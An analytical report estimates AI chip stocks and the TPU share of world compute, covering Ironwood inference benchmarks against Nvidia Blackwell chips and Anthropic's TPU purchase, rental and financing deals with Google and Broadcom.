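Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two dies in each GPU separately. Epoch AI's model, which divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices, gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its Blackwell count is about 15% too low, and rounding does not explain the gap, because 2.54 million GPUs would have appeared on the slide as about 5 million dies. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to the older generation or assumed prices that were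 slightly too high.

Replacing the modelled counts with Nvidia's would add about 1.2 million H100e of Blackwells and remove 0.3 million H100e of Hoppers. This would raise the world total by 4 or 5% and lower the TPU share at the end of 2025 from 19% to 18%. The effect would be smaller if some of the missing Blackwells were B100s, a less powerful version.

Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon was less accurate. It first estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and wrote in a January table note that it was "relatively confident" the number exceeded 2 million. In February, Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI's estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed number, and it corrected the estimate in March. It had started from satellite images and company statements about two large data center sites, which together held about a million of the chips,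 and then scaled up using rough guesses about those sites' share of Amazon's total.

This mistake barely affects the TPU share, because a Trainium2 chip is only about two thirds of an H100e. Removing 1.1 million of them lowers the world total by 0.7 million H100e, which roughly cancels the missing Blackwells. The shares given above for 2024 and 2025 already use the lower count. The mistake is more worrying because it shows how far off a careful outside estimate can be. Google has never disclosed a number that would allow the same check of the TPU estimate. If the TPU estimate were also 1.8 times too high, TPUs would have provided only about 12% of the stock at the end of 2025. An error that large is unlikely, because the TPU estimate is tied to revenue that Broadcom reports. The Nvidia model also starts from revenue, and its error was much smaller.

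The total also leaves out Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi, and accelerators from startups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks these together are probably less than 10% of the world's stock. If they were a full 10%, the TPU share would drop from 19% to 17%. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, but most of them are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Amazon's Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, is also missing, but Morgan Stanley had forecast production of only about 180,000 that year. Gaming GPUs are excluded on purpose.

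These corrections are all small compared with the uncertainty in the TPU estimate itself, and most of them lower the share. For the end of 2025, 15 to 20% is a better guess than a share much above 20%.

### What peak speed leaves out

Because H100e figures compare peak speeds, they don't account for memory, the network between chips, or how close real software gets to the peak. For example, the H200 has 141 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB, but both count as one H100e. Epoch AI says the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Inference often depends more on how quickly a chip moves data in and out of memory.

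The best public test of how this affects TPUs is in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), which compares Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300, the two main Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis ran the open model Qwen3.5 397B on each chip with 8-bit arithmetic and counted the tokens it processed (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A chip can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, so the results depend on how fast each user receives text.

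| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed, in H100e | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second for each user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

Ironwood's rated speed is about 8% lower than that of Nvidia's B200 or B300. At the slow setting it processed 5% more tokens than they did, so H100e understates its performance there. But at that setting users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token from Ironwood, compared with 3.8 seconds from the B200 and 2.4 seconds from the B300.

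At the fast setting the comparison reverses, and Ironwood processes an estimated 14% fewer tokens per hour than a B200 and 18% fewer than a B300. Its tokens are still 19% cheaper than the B200's, but only because the chip costs less to run. These estimates are derived from the costs in the table. At the slow setting Ironwood delivered 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 5% more per hour, so an hour on a B200 costs about 1.43 times as much as an hour on Ironwood. At the fast setting the B200's tokens cost only 1.23 times as much as Ironwood's, so the B200 must produce more of them per hour. Ibarra and colleagues likewise report that Nvidia's chips have the higher raw throughput across most of the range.

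H100e therefore looks like a fair measure of Ironwood for 8-bit inference, with errors of up to about 15% in either direction. Ironwood's advantage in cost per token, which is larger at Google's internal costs, is no reason to raise the TPU share of computing power. That advantage comes from the same low price that makes the TPU share of spending so small.

Using 4-bit arithmetic shifts the comparison towards Nvidia. Storing and multiplying numbers in 4 bits instead of 8 lets a chip process more tokens but somewhat reduces quality. Blackwell GPUs support 4-bit arithmetic in hardware, while Ironwood does not, and Ibarra and colleagues say that Nvidia keeps its lead when companies use it. H100e is based on 8-bit performance, so it overstates the TPU share to the extent that companies run their models in 4 bits. The TPU 8i supports 4-bit arithmetic, which should remove this bias for future production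 but not for the chips already installed.

Software also affects performance. At mid-range response times, Nvidia's GB300 systems delivered about 30% better performance per dollar than Ironwood when they used disaggregated serving, which reads a prompt and writes the answer on separate chips. The TPU software for outside customers was not yet optimized for this technique. Google has used it internally for years, so the result probably understates the performance Google gets from its own TPUs.

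These tests also cover Ironwood, which was still rare at the end of 2025. It provided only 6% of the TPU computing power that Broadcom had delivered by early November, while the v6e provided two thirds. Newer chips tend to be better at inference than their peak speed suggests. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. By the end of 2025, more than half of Nvidia's computing power was already in Blackwells, so TPUs probably provided a smaller share of the world's inference capacity than their 19% of H100e implies. The difference should have narrowed during 2026, as Ironwood replaced older TPUs in production.

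## How much TPU capacity goes to Anthropic and other outside customers?

Outside customers will probably use about a quarter of the TPUs made in 2026, mostly to train and run Anthropic's Claude models. The evidence is consistent with a share from a sixth to a little over a third. No company has published the number of TPUs delivered to outside customers, so the estimate has to start from the dollar value of orders and the power capacity in gigawatts.

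### Owning TPUs and using them

Google can use the TPUs in its data centers for its own work or rent them to customers, and it can also supply TPUs to data centers that others control. Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian told an investor conference that Google makes money from TPUs by renting them out, selling whole systems to customers such as Anthropic, and selling through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

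Epoch AI attributes every TPU to Google in its data on who owns AI chips. That is correct for rented chips, but Google's holdings, about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, are therefore larger than the compute it has for its own models. If Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors, rents 600,000 Ironwoods, it is using 1.4 million H100e of the compute counted as Google's. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that it would revisit the rule for later quarters because Broadcom was about to start selling TPUs to outside customers.

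Sold chips are hard to assign to an owner because Anthropic does not necessarily own the TPUs in the data centers it controls. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a deal in June 2026 in which a specially created company would borrow about $36 billion, buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. By July that company had about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom had guaranteed $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. An accurate table of owners would list these chips under neither Google nor Anthropic.

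### The Anthropic agreements

In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars that would bring "well over a gigawatt" of capacity online in 2026. It did not say how many chips it would rent and how many it would buy.

The usual estimate of how many TPUs Anthropic will buy and how many it will rent comes from SemiAnalysis. In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that Broadcom would sell Anthropic 400,000 Ironwoods in finished racks for about $10 billion, and that Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 through Google Cloud. They estimated the rental contract at $42 billion, which would explain most of the $49 billion that Google Cloud had just added to its order backlog. Renting works out to $70,000 per chip and buying to $25,000, but the rent also covers the building, the electricity and Google's profit for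 the length of the contract.

Broadcom confirmed part of this in December. CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings* reported that, according to Hock Tan, Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of Ironwood racks in one quarter and another $11 billion in the next. Tan did not say how many chips the orders included. Since then, the companies have mostly described the deal in gigawatts, and the figures for later years have grown with nearly every statement.

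| Statement | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | well over 1 GW | – | – |
| Broadcom, March 2026 | 1 GW | more than 3 GW | – |
| Broadcom, April 2026 | 1 GW | about 3.5 GW, starting in 2027 | – |
| Broadcom, June 2026 | over 1 GW | 5 GW, starting in 2027 | – |
| Broadcom, September 2026 | 1 GW | 5 GW | up to 10 GW more |

The March figures are from SiliconANGLE (2026) and the June figures are from AllMind's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*. Public figures for the size of the April agreement differ. Anthropic (2026) announced only "multiple gigawatts", while Broadcom reported about 3.5 gigawatts in a securities filing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Anthropic later put the agreement with Google and Broadcom at five gigawatts in a funding statement published by the Singaporean state investor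 GIC, and Broadcom gave the same figure in June. The companies may have enlarged the deal, or the higher figure may include capacity that Google supplies itself.

Under the September forecast, which Millward reported, Broadcom would deliver Ironwoods in 2026 and the newer TPU 8i in 2027. Tan also said that the chips Broadcom ships over the next two years might not all be deployed within that period.

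### What Anthropic's securities filing adds

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, made public on October 26, 2026, is the best evidence of how binding these plans are. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033 or pay the difference, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the minimum was $114.5 billion in the version filed a week earlier. The newer minimum is nearly three times SemiAnalysis's estimate for the original rental deal, but it covers cloud services, and these accounts don't show that all of it is for TPUs.

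Anthropic has agreed to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125 to $150 billion. Google is only one of the providers, and Anthropic leaves the sum out of its table of contractual commitments because the amount depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*).

How much TPU capacity Anthropic gets through Broadcom is less clear. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide and manage data centers for Anthropic in return for $125.2 billion of rent over five years. Most of that rent is probably for Broadcom's TPUs. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's yearly commitment to Broadcom at 39% of Broadcom's revenue, which was roughly $64 billion in fiscal 2025. That comes to about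 $25 billion a year, the same as the average yearly rent under Anthropic Direct.

Broadcom will also let Anthropic pay rent with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt each quarter. The published contracts redact the price of each pod of chips, which is needed to convert these dollar amounts into a chip count.

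### From gigawatts and dollars to chips

An Ironwood chip draws about 960 watts, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double that. A million chips (2.3 million H100e) therefore need about 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's "well over a gigawatt" in 2026 is consistent with one million chips, but also with 700,000 or 800,000 that year and the rest later.

The dollar figures are harder to reconcile with Broadcom's stated capacity. At $25,000 per chip, the $21 billion from both Broadcom orders would buy 840,000 Ironwoods, which would need 1.6 gigawatts. Broadcom says it is delivering about one gigawatt, enough for about 520,000 chips, which would make the price $40,000 each. Broadcom's gigawatt may exclude cooling and other overheads, or SemiAnalysis's price may have been too low. The $35 billion of financing, which Millward reports was for the same gigawatt, suggests a higher price, although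 it may have paid for more than the racks.

Even $25,000 is about twice the $12,000 that Google is thought to pay for an Ironwood, since a rack also contains processors, cables, cooling and networking. Treating rack sales as chip sales would therefore roughly double the chip count. But Broadcom lists Anthropic as a separate customer, so an analyst who counts only Google's share of Broadcom's revenue could miss Anthropic's chips.

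Rack sales don't seem to have distorted the figures for the summer of 2026 much. Broadcom's estimated TPU revenue in its third fiscal quarter was $11,900 to $13,000 per chip. If one chip in ten had been sold in a rack at $25,000 per chip and the rest had sold for $12,000, the average would have been $13,300, which is above that range. This is weak evidence, because the chip count is derived from Broadcom's revenue. Any distortion may also be temporary. The investment site Value the Markets reported in June 2026 that Broadcom would supply only chips instead of the complete systems it had planned. If that is right, revenue per chip should stay closer to the chip price, although Anthropic may still pay more per chip than Google does.

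### Other buyers

Most of the other known customers rent their TPUs. Tan said that Apple, the model developer Cohere and the research startup Safe Superintelligence (SSI) use TPUs through Google's cloud. None has disclosed how many it uses.

Meta is the most important potential new customer. SemiAnalysis told its clients in November 2025 that Meta would be a big TPU customer, and Tom's Hardware reported that Meta entered talks in February 2026 on deployments worth several billion dollars. The talks may not lead to an order, and Meta agreed that same month to buy "millions" of Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis also named xAI and OpenAI as potential customers, but OpenAI has since begun receiving its own chip from Broadcom.

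Google Cloud's revenue of $24.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026 included its first sales of TPU systems. The total doesn't show how much those sales contributed, so estimates of the size of the business still rely on forecasts.

| Forecast of Google's TPU sales to outsiders | Second half of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, power | 0.3 GW | 3.2 GW | 4.2 GW |
| Morgan Stanley, revenue | – | $84 billion | $108 billion |
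| Evercore, revenue | – | $75 billion | $113 billion |

IEEE ComSoc reports that the Morgan Stanley figures are from August 2026 and exclude cloud rentals. The Evercore figures are from EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028* (2026). The two banks' figures are within about 12% of each other, but the banks probably rely on much the same public statements.

It is unclear how these forecasts relate to Broadcom's. Morgan Stanley's 0.3 gigawatts for late 2026 is far below the one gigawatt Broadcom says it is delivering to Anthropic, so Morgan Stanley is probably counting only the systems that Google itself sells. For 2027, adding Morgan Stanley's 3.2 gigawatts to Broadcom's 5 could count some chips twice. Morgan Stanley's revenue forecast works out to about $26 billion per gigawatt, or $50,000 per chip at Ironwood's power use. This also suggests that $25,000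 may be low for a complete system, although Google will mostly be selling newer chips by then.

### The outside share of 2026 output

Broadcom will deliver about 3.2 million TPUs in calendar 2026, according to the earlier estimate based on its revenue. The table converts gigawatts to chip counts at 1.9 kilowatts per chip.

| What outside customers receive in 2026 | Chips | Share of Broadcom's TPUs |
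|---|---|---|
| Only Broadcom's 1 GW for Anthropic | 520,000 | 16% |
| That plus 0.3 GW of systems sold by Google | 680,000 | 21% |
| All of Anthropic's one million | 1,000,000 | 31% |
| One million plus the 0.3 GW | 1,160,000 | 36% |

The lowest figure is probably too low because it leaves out everything that Anthropic and others rent from Google. The highest requires Anthropic to receive all one million of its chips within the year, but Broadcom was still planning to speed up its Ironwood deliveries in the last quarter. If the share were 25% of output, or about 800,000 chips, it would need 1.5 gigawatts, which is consistent with "well over a gigawatt". Counting the 400,000 chips that MediaTek may supply to Google would lower that share to 22%.

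Outside customers' share of computing power is probably slightly higher than their share of chips, because some of the TPUs Google received early in the year were the smaller v6e. If TPU output for the year is about 6.5 million H100e, a figure extrapolated from the two quarters with estimates, 800,000 Ironwoods would make up 28% of it.

These shares cover only new chips. There is too little evidence to estimate how many older TPUs Google was renting out at the end of 2025.

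The outside share should rise sharply in 2027. At Ironwood's power use, Broadcom's 5 gigawatts for Anthropic would amount to 2.6 million chips, nearly half of the 5.5 million TPUs implied by Broadcom's revenue forecast. Broadcom CEO Hock Tan expects Anthropic to become the company's largest XPU customer that year, ahead of Google. Google would also get chips through MediaTek, and it would use some of its Broadcom chips to serve Anthropic through its cloud.

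### Do outside sales threaten Nvidia?

Patel and colleagues estimate that an Ironwood TPU costs Google 44% less to own and run than a chip in Nvidia's GB200 servers. Customers who rent TPUs also pay Google's profit margin, but could still save up to about 30% compared with the GB200 and 41% compared with the newer GB300. One reason for the gap is that Nvidia earns its high margin on the processors, switches and cables around its GPUs as well as on the GPUs.

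They also think rated speeds make Nvidia's chips look faster than they are. Even in tests designed to keep the chips as busy as possible, Nvidia's Hopper GPUs reached about 80% of their rated speed and Blackwells between 70 and 80%, because the chips can't get enough power to sustain their top clock speed. Google had less reason to inflate its ratings while it was the main user of TPUs. SemiAnalysis's later benchmark of Ironwood supports the cost advantage, but it found that Nvidia's chips still process more tokens under most conditions.

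TPUs can hurt Nvidia even when its customers don't buy them. SemiAnalysis calculated that OpenAI had cut the cost of its Nvidia fleet by about 30% before using any TPUs, because Nvidia offered to invest in OpenAI to keep its business. This account of Nvidia's motives is an interpretation, and Nvidia might have invested anyway, but a customer with a credible alternative can usually get a better deal.

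Supply is the main obstacle. Nvidia has secured about 60% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, according to Tom's Hardware, while Broadcom has about 15% for all its customers. Google is also short of TPUs, and Epoch AI cites an analyst's claim that the shortage has forced it to buy many Nvidia GPUs. If so, selling a TPU to Anthropic may lead Google to buy another GPU, so Nvidia would lose little business.

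Google has also struggled to find enough buildings with electrical power. Patel and colleagues say signing a contract with a new data center supplier can take up to three years. Google avoids this delay by promising to pay Fluidstack's rent if Fluidstack cannot. Fluidstack is a smaller cloud company that installs TPUs in buildings owned by former cryptocurrency miners.

Software limits the number of potential TPU customers. Google keeps its best tools for programming TPUs internal, and SemiAnalysis calls the release of Google's compiler and related code the critical missing ingredient. Anthropic can manage without these tools because it employs former Google compiler engineers who write their own low-level code, which few other companies could do.

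That leaves the business heavily dependent on Anthropic. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based computing from SpaceX's AI subsidiary, although either side can end those contracts in 2027. Its commitments to all suppliers total $895.4 billion. Of that, $69.8 billion is due in the year from September 30, 2026, which it can cover with the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments it held on that date. Later payments depend on its revenue continuing to grow quickly. Broadcom is far more exposed to Anthropic than Google is, as Anthropic's minimum spending with Google equals only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue.

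The threat to Nvidia is modest in 2026 but could be serious by 2028. Even if outside customers receive a million TPUs this year, that is about an eighth of the 8.2 million data center GPUs that Fubon expects Nvidia to ship. Ten gigawatts for Anthropic in 2028 would be roughly 5 million chips at Ironwood's power use, or over 40% of Fubon's forecast for Nvidia that year. Reaching that total depends on Anthropic's growth, and on Broadcom securing enough chip packaging and Anthropic having the buildings ready in time.
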